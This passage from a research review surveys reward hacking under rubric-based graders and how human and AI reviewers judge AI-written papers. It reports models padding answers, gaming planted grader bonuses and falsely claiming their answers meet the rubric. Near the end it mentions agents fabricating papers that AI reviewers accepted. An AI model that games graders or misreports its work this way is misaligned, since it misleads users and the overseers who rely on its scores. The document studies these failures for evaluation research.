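Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the grader credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected, and used language models to describe and sort them. In a third of the cases, the grader gave credit although the answer missed one of the criterion's several requirements. In about a fifth, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the specific claim that the criterion required. The grader also commonly gave credit for claims that it inferred but the answer never stated, and for recommendations without the required explanation.

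The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were almost the same and barely changed during training. This is the clearest evidence against the simplest version of the prediction from peer review, that pressure from a grader simply moves errors from one kind to another. If it did, a better grader should have left a different mix, and the mix should have changed as the model learned.

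It isn't conclusive, because the categories describe how the grader went wrong, not what was wrong with the answer. If a model stopped giving wrong doses and started leaving out warnings, both might be categorized as the grader missing one part of a criterion. The count also leaves out errors the panel missed, and AI judges make many of the same errors.

Checks against human experts suggest that the panel is a better test of the weak grader than of the strong one. On about 3,200 verdicts by medical experts and a similar number by science experts, the strong grader agreed with the humans about as well as the panel members did, and the weak grader somewhat less well. When the panel overruled the strong grader, a human expert might have agreed with either, so the strong grader's exploitation rates of 15–28% are less certain than the rise in exploitation under the weak grader.

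### Faults that the rubric left out

The same panel then compared the model's medical answers from before and after training against the strong grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The table shows their average ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
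|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults. During training, the share of content criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score for avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain, from 26% to 60%, was on safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any answer without knowing much about the question. Answers also became nearly three times as long.

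The model improved on what the rubrics listed and got worse on what they mostly left out, so errors did move to where the grader wasn't checking. This was not the shift that the error categories would have shown, in which one listed fault replaces another.

Factual correctness seems to have fallen mainly because the model said more. When its answer to a prompt met more of the content criteria, the answer usually contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false didn't rise. The judges' instructions also favoured short answers. Judges were to give the lowest accuracy rating to any answer with five or more false claims, however long it was, and to rank a long list with several errors below a short accurate answer. Patients might well agree with that ranking, but it accounts for some of the preference for the untrained model.

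On HealthBench questions, where answers grew less, the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between the rubrics' contents and the decline as a correlation, and they trained each combination of grader and field only once.

### Adding up the criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal in smaller models, using separate criteria that physicians wrote for HealthBench and that were not used in training. A model's score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, which resemble those used in training, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on the physicians' separate criteria, which concern whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for the case, one of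 which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to what rubrics omit, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it more to adding the criteria together. In a weighted sum, points for a reminder to drink fluids can offset points lost for not deciding whether the patient needs emergency care. To test this before any training, the researchers edited answers to 300 medical prompts and graded them again. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, which was no more than the change from a harmless paraphrase.

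They then trained models with identically worded criteria, but grouped the criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. These models scored 34.9 on the physicians' criteria instead of 26.0, recovering about a third of the loss. Training models to give answers 42% shorter recovered almost nothing, so long answers were probably a symptom of the problem, not its cause.

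No way of combining the criteria brought the physicians' score above 37, far below the untrained model's 54. Omissions could account for much of the remaining loss, so the two explanations are compatible. The reversal also depended on the task. In comparable tests, quality fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing. A language model applied the physicians' criteria, so the physicians' score doesn't measure what a physician would think of the answers.

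### Which weaknesses a model finds

In the experiments so far, nobody knew the grader's weaknesses in advance, but Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known weaknesses in theirs. They added a 0.5 bonus to the reward whenever an answer had a particular irrelevant feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a specific layout. They recorded the ordinary score separately, so they could see when the bonus started to drive training.

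They tested each of the four features on two tasks, following instructions and answering HealthBench's medical questions. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and its reward kept rising while its ordinary score levelled off or fell. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

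Exploitation began at step 68 in the earliest run and step 478 in the latest. It tended to start earlier when the rewarded feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones, although six runs are too few to establish a pattern. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the other two runs, the feature was so rare in the model's normal answers that training could hardly ever reward it. This fits the idea that a model learning by trial and error must produce a trick by chance before training can reinforce it. But adding a blessing to an answer is much easier than hiding an error in one, so the experiment is better evidence about surface cues than about blind spots.

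A model's earlier training can make it more likely to learn to game a grader. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to imitate answers that a larger model had written with the rubric in view, then trained it on rubric scores for science questions. After 600 steps, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75% of its answers for containing claims that they were correct or met the requirements. One such answer, with claims that it was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric's criteria, received full marks, while another model's answer to the same question actually set out the mathematics and received 0.65.

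The researchers then told the same grader not to give credit for such claims, and the first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The other model's score hardly changed, falling from 0.894 to 0.889. In that model's first stage, the larger model had guided it word by word as it made its own attempts, instead of giving it finished answers to copy.

The grader was capable of seeing through the trick once it had the right instruction, but somebody had to notice the trick first.

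### Harder targets

If a fixed rubric gives a model a stable target, changing the rubric should make shortcuts less rewarding. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) varied the rubric by removing a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step before calculating the reward. They scored all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores were still comparable.

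Without dropout, the training grader's score for a model's HealthBench answers rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the largest model trained, with 8 billion parameters.

| | Medicine, best score | Medicine, late in training | Science, best score | Science, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
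| All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 50% removed | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout made little difference to the best score but reduced the decline afterwards. On the science questions, the score fell 16 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 22 without it.

Removing half the criteria helped most with those that require some thought about the particular question. In medicine, answers met 44% of the criteria for considering the patient's context when half the criteria were removed and 31% when all were kept, while the share for good communication was almost the same in both cases. In science, comparisons improved more than examples. A fixed rubric seems to hurt performance most on the demanding criteria, while generic requirements such as clear organisation remain easy to meet with a template. Late in training on the full science rubrics, every answer reached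 the maximum length, and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

An author who sends a paper to several journals is similarly unsure what each set of reviewers will ask for. Dropout changes the criteria but not the grader, so the comparison is limited. If the grader tends to give credit for claims that an answer never makes, removing half the criteria won't fix that.

A developer can also try to find the loopholes before training. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent write poor answers that met every criterion and another revise the rubric to catch them, for up to seven rounds. One original rubric checked only that an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks. Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. But the attacking agent can only find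 loopholes that another model flags as faults. *CARE* (2026) argues for updating rubrics during training as well, because models can develop new kinds of reward hacking that the original criteria don't cover.

Developers also need to know when to stop training. Under the weak grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had peaked. They found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probabilities the model assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities, the more of the rubric's content the model had learned. In all four main runs this measure closely tracked the panel's score, and under the weak grader it stopped improving midway through training. It probably can't detect faults that the rubric doesn't mention, because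 the model wrote the answers to satisfy that rubric.

### Training on experts' own judgements

No published study seems to have trained a model on grades from human domain experts and then tested whether its errors moved to places those experts don't check. Medical studies come closest, but they use the experts in other ways.

Some graders use criteria that experts helped write. For *ClinAlign* (2026), physicians selected, revised and extended rubrics that GPT-5.1 had drafted, which produced 7,034 training examples. Training on these examples raised a small model's score on a difficult part of HealthBench from 5.2% to 22.9%. However, HealthBench also uses rubrics, so the score can't show whether faults that rubrics miss increased.

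Others correct the reference answers. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) compares two models that differed only in the reference answers used to train them. On a test marked with revised answers, the model trained on the revised answers scored 71.4% and the one trained on the original answers scored 62.6%. This 8.8-point gap is much smaller than the 27% of reference answers that differed between the two sets, so the model trained on the original answers evidently didn't learn all their mistakes. Training may average out scattered mistakes better than a consistent one, which rewards the same error every time.

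More often, experts judge the model after automated training. *Doctor-R1* (2025) had two licensed physicians rate the trained model, and in *CLR-voyance* (2026) clinicians checked the automated criteria and compared models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), which reports the most encouraging result, clinicians compared the trained and original models blind on 97 simulated cases and found the trained model's plan for managing the patient more appropriate in 75% of them. They mostly saw no difference in tone, but preferred the trained model's in 30% of cases and the original's in 8%. Both models rarely made obvious safety errors.

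This counts against any claim that automated grading always makes answers worse in experts' eyes. The original model was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is far more capable than the small models in the rubric experiments. It trained on simulated clinical encounters instead of single questions. But clinicians' approval also rises when a model learns to hide its mistakes from them. To tell real improvement from hidden mistakes, somebody would have to check the plans against evidence the raters didn't have, such as what later happened to real patients.

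Expert approval could soon become a training signal in ordinary clinical work. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes training clinical AI on cases where clinicians override its recommendations, with the aim of reducing overrides as the system learns their judgement. Overrides would also become rarer if the remaining bad recommendations were ones clinicians tend not to notice. A hospital could find out which was happening by having a separate team investigate a random sample of accepted recommendations.

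## AI-written research before human and automated reviewers

Some AI systems now produce whole research papers, and a few teams have had experts review them. AI models also review papers, which could help if they notice what people overlook. Both human and AI reviews assess finished work, so they reveal more about what gets past reviewers than about how a model changes under pressure to satisfy them.

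### A workshop paper by The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, developed at the Japanese company Sakana AI with university researchers, is one of the two systems that Luo and colleagues found choosing experiments by their test scores. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe sending three of The AI Scientist's papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing papers that might be AI-generated.

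One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two papers did not meet the threshold. The team withdrew the top-scoring paper, as agreed in advance, so it never went through the final stage of review, when the organisers could still have rejected it. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges this, though Lu and colleagues report that the organisers would very probably have accepted the paper.

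Three typical submissions to this workshop would have produced about two acceptances, so one acceptance is unremarkable. The information scientist Jodi Schneider says in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* that a mediocre graduate student could have done as well.

People also did a lot of selecting. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system proposed about 40 ideas and the team chose three. The team ran the system several times on each idea and submitted the best paper for each. It also checked that the code ran and did what the idea required. The workshop's reviewers therefore saw only papers that experts with access to the code had already screened, so the test can't show how often the system produces a passable paper.

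The successful paper asked whether a neural network would cope better with unfamiliar arithmetic expressions if training penalised large changes in how it represented successive symbols. It found no significant improvement. Yamada and colleagues then examined the paper and its code, and found these faults:

| Fault | Where a reader could find it |
|---|---|
| About 57% overlap between the training and test data | Only in the code |
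| A description that could mislead readers about which part of the network the penalty applied to | Unclear in the paper, settled by the code |
| A caption that misinterpreted a graph | In the paper |
| A claim about two models that a graph contradicted | In the paper |
| Credit to a textbook for another team's well-known invention | In the paper, for anyone who knew the field |

Yamada and colleagues printed two of the three reviewers' reports, and neither mentions any of these faults. One reviewer wrote that the penalty applied to the network's hidden state, its running memory of the expression, when it applied to the encoding of the input. The reviewers asked for a clearer explanation of why the penalty should help, and for tests on more tasks and other kinds of network. These requests are sensible, but a reviewer could make them of many machine learning papers without checking whether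 the results were right.

The most serious fault is the overlap, a form of data leakage. A test full of repeated questions is a poor measure of performance on unfamiliar expressions, so the paper's negative result may be wrong. Reviewers could not have seen the overlap without the code, though they could have noticed the caption and the contradicted claim. Yamada and colleagues still considered the paper technically sound and a borderline acceptance for a workshop, so the reviewers' verdict was reasonable by that standard.

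An earlier version of the system made worse mistakes. An independent evaluation cited by Liu, Wang and colleagues found incorrect or invented numbers in four of its seven papers. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), which describes another paper-writing system, warns that AI reviewers can't catch such errors either if they read only the manuscript. *FARS* (2026), which describes a third system, therefore pairs expert reviews of the system's papers with an audit of the source files. Luo and colleagues found that audits are much more accurate with access to logs and code.

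### Judges who had already studied the question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, recruited judges who knew far more about the question than a workshop reviewer normally would. They took a central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who had written the original paper to grade the agent's version as a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed in character. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and separate credit for computing.

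The authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the paper on changing data 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The literature reviews impressed them, and the agents had done all the engineering without help. But the agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them within hours and wrote up what remained as negative results. In the paper on changing data, the agent tried a few signals, none of which worked, and concluded that no working signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

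Nguyen had worked on the same problem and knew the closest earlier work, so he could say that the agent's contribution in that paper repeated one existing paper and covered a fraction of another. A reviewer new to the subject might have taken the paper for a thorough negative result. Both sets of authors also recognised the agents' first hypotheses as similar to their own early approaches, which made it easier to see that the agents had started sensibly but stopped too soon.

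The experts' deep knowledge helped less in finding faults that nobody else could see. Each agent could send its drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished PDF, and this reviewer raised many of the same objections, such as that failure with six hand-designed statistics doesn't prove that nothing would work. The experts differed mainly in treating such objections as fatal, whereas the AI reviews listed them among many minor complaints and usually recommended a "weak reject".

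The agents responded to criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. After ten or more rounds of revision, the papers described more accurately how little they had shown, but they were no closer to answering the question. Both agents also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the most lenient tool available, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the agents' logs. Seven of 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to p-hack or pick out favourable results, but the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, nevertheless thought its results clearly came from choices made after the fact, and an agent that reports negative results honestly can still choose its tests badly.

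Two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents' research would fail. The judges knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred answers to the questions and were co-authors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They repeated the task on changing data with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures, so a fault in one model or its software is a less likely explanation. But both models are from mid-2026, and newer ones may do better.

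The study also lacked a comparison with people. A human team given six days and the same question might also have had its paper rejected, since NeurIPS rejects most submissions. Because the experts rejected everything they saw, we can't tell how well they would have separated good AI research from bad.

The two tests don't show that experts are more likely than workshop reviewers to reject AI-written papers, because the tests used different systems and different standards. People had also picked the best of The AI Scientist's papers but had not done the same for the agents' papers. A fair test would send the same AI-written papers both to ordinary blind reviewers and to people who had already studied the question.

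### Errors planted for AI reviewers

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The models caught nearly all the errors in a first version of the test, so Litvak made the task harder, partly by deleting important information instead of inserting mistakes. The table shows some of the results.

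| System | Errors caught, of 100 | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Refine.ink (commercial) | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 | 227 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial) | 30 | 125 |
| All systems together | 93 | 3,641 from the 11 in the ranking |

Reviewers in the BMJ's trial found about three of nine planted errors. The AI models were tested on different errors and papers, so the comparison is loose, but the best models are clearly useful for finding errors visible in the text. GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents a paper.

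Combining systems helped because they caught different errors, but running the same model three times added nothing. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which planted errors in papers from eight subject areas, also found that models differ. When three models used the same reviewing software, only about 32% of the errors caught by at least one model were caught by all three. Litvak reports that the best setup in that study caught 71.6% of the planted errors.

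All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. One paper originally said that the researchers had registered their plan in advance and reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Litvak deleted those statements, which left open the possibility of p-hacking, and no system flagged this. The failure is worrying because dropped analyses are among the errors that human reviewers are least able to see. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would certainly have asked about p-hacking, but no people took part in the test. The ordinary reviewers in Chauvin and colleagues' study also missed most omissions from trial reports, so people may well tend to miss omissions too.

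Litvak didn't measure false alarms. The best system made about 51 comments per paper to catch seven planted errors, and the 11 ranked systems together made about 364. Many of the other comments probably repeat one another or point out real faults in the original papers, but an editor would have to read them to find out. Systems that caught more errors also tended to comment more, and commenting more would raise the number of catches even if some comments were poor.

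The planted errors are also somewhat uncertain, because Litvak spot-checked them but did not verify all 100 by hand. A language model decided whether each comment matched a planted error. Nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real manuscripts, where omissions may be more or less common.

### How much variety a panel of AI reviewers adds

False alarms are easier to judge when experts read the comments. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 review comments on 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some comments came from the journals' reviewers and the rest from three AI models, which had access to web search, the supplementary files and, for most papers, the code. The scientists judged whether each comment was correct, whether it was significant and whether it gave enough evidence.

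| Reviewer | Comments that were correct | Comments that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer but fewer trivial comments. Part of that advantage may come from the study's design, which limited each AI reviewer to five comments and required quotations to support them. Human reviewers averaged about nine comments and could mention typing errors. A person asked for only their five best points would probably score higher too.

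About 26% of the AI comments made points that no human reviewer had raised, and scientists judged 82% of these correct. The AI reviewers were particularly good at checking statistical assumptions and reading code. One scientist was impressed that an AI reviewer had opened the code, which the scientist seldom did because it took so long.

AI reviewers made the same criticisms as one another more often than human reviewers did. The researchers compared each reviewer's comments on a paper with every other reviewer's comments on it, and counted two comments as overlapping if they made the same criticism of the same part of the paper. Of the pairs of comments from two AI reviewers, 21.0% overlapped, compared with 3.1% of pairs from two human reviewers.

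The sevenfold difference is partly due to length. If two reviewers make five comments each and share two, two of the 25 possible pairs match, or 8%. If they make ten comments each and share four, they share the same proportion of their comments, but only four of 100 pairs match, or 4%. AI reviews averaged 4.2 comments and human reviews 8.8. A typical AI comment therefore had about 0.21 × 4.2 ≈ 0.9 matches in another AI's review, and a typical human comment about 0.031 × 8.8 ≈ 0.3 in another person's. Allowing for length, AI reviewers still overlapped about three times as much as people did.

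In the same study, a single AI reviewer made 26.9% of the criticisms that a human reviewer had made. If three AI reviewers had each found 26.9% independently, together they would have found about 61%. They found 46.3%, about what two independent reviewers would find. Agreement among three AI reviewers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent reviewers would be. Kohli found the same for AI judges on a much simpler task.

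The scientists' written comments described 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviewers. The most common was not knowing a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not releasing details that the laboratory CERN normally keeps internal. In 37 cases, scientists complained that an AI reviewer had said something was missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 accused a paper on air pollution of ignoring a known bias, although the paper described a procedure for correcting it. AI reviewers can also make the opposite error and miss real omissions, as in Litvak's test.

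The scientists rated comments that human and AI reviewers had already made, so this study's results were unlikely to include faults that no reviewer had mentioned.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

The most favourable evidence comes from AAAI, a large AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference gave one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review in 2025. The reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under $1 each. They contained no scores or recommendations and added to the human reviews without replacing any.

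Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members. Respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage, for identifying technical errors, was 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. On the other three criteria, respondents thought AI reviews exaggerated minor issues, made technical errors and gave unhelpful suggestions more often than human ones did.

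About 47% of committee members agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

The survey measured the opinions of people who chose to respond and who knew which reviews came from an AI. The preference for AI reviews was stronger among authors, who may value detailed suggestions more than an editor would. Authors also can't tell whether a review missed a fault they never noticed themselves.

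Biswas and colleagues therefore also planted 783 errors in copies of papers from the previous year's conference. The full system, which examined each paper in five specialised stages before writing a review, caught 64%, compared with 43% for a single prompt to a model. The full system did best on errors of correctness, at 76%, and worst on errors about a paper's significance, at 45%. The stage devoted to significance had caught 53% of those, so the final review omitted some errors that the system had found. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study had similar trouble deciding which problems mattered most.

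### Training against the reviewers

None of these accounts reports training a system against the reviewers who judged it. Lu and colleagues built The AI Scientist from off-the-shelf models. Kirgis and colleagues' agents revised their drafts after reading AI reviews, but this didn't change the underlying model, and the agents never received the experts' grades. The reviewing systems also relied mostly on prompts. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) lists AAAI's system among those that use general models without training them to review.

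The models had almost certainly learned from human preferences during their general training, so they may already have written in ways people tend to approve of. But nobody had rewarded them for getting research past these particular reviewers. The faults that got through were therefore mostly the result of filtering by the reviewers and by the people who chose what to submit.

Other researchers have used automated reviews to train a model that writes papers. CycleResearcher, described in *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), gets its reward from CycleReviewer, a model trained to imitate human reviewers' scores. This is much closer to expert-graded reward, but the automated reviewer's mistakes matter more because the writing model can learn to exploit them.

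The reviewer that Lu and colleagues built for The AI Scientist shows how an average can hide such mistakes. On ICLR papers published after its model's training data ended, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on accepted and rejected papers, was 66%. That matched how well one NeurIPS committee predicted another's decisions in 2021. But the automated reviewer would have accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR rejected, whereas a NeurIPS committee accepted 17% of the papers that the other rejected. It was also much less likely than a NeurIPS committee to reject an accepted paper. These figures are only roughly comparable because the papers came from different conferences. Still, a reviewer that accepts half of the papers a conference rejects would give a model in training many chances to be rewarded for weak work.

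Liu, Wang and colleagues cite BadScientist, a study in which AI agents fabricated papers without running any experiments and AI reviewing systems accepted up to 82% of them. Some reviewers raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still scored it high enough for acceptance. A person reading the review might act on those concerns, but a training process that used only the score would reward the fabrication.
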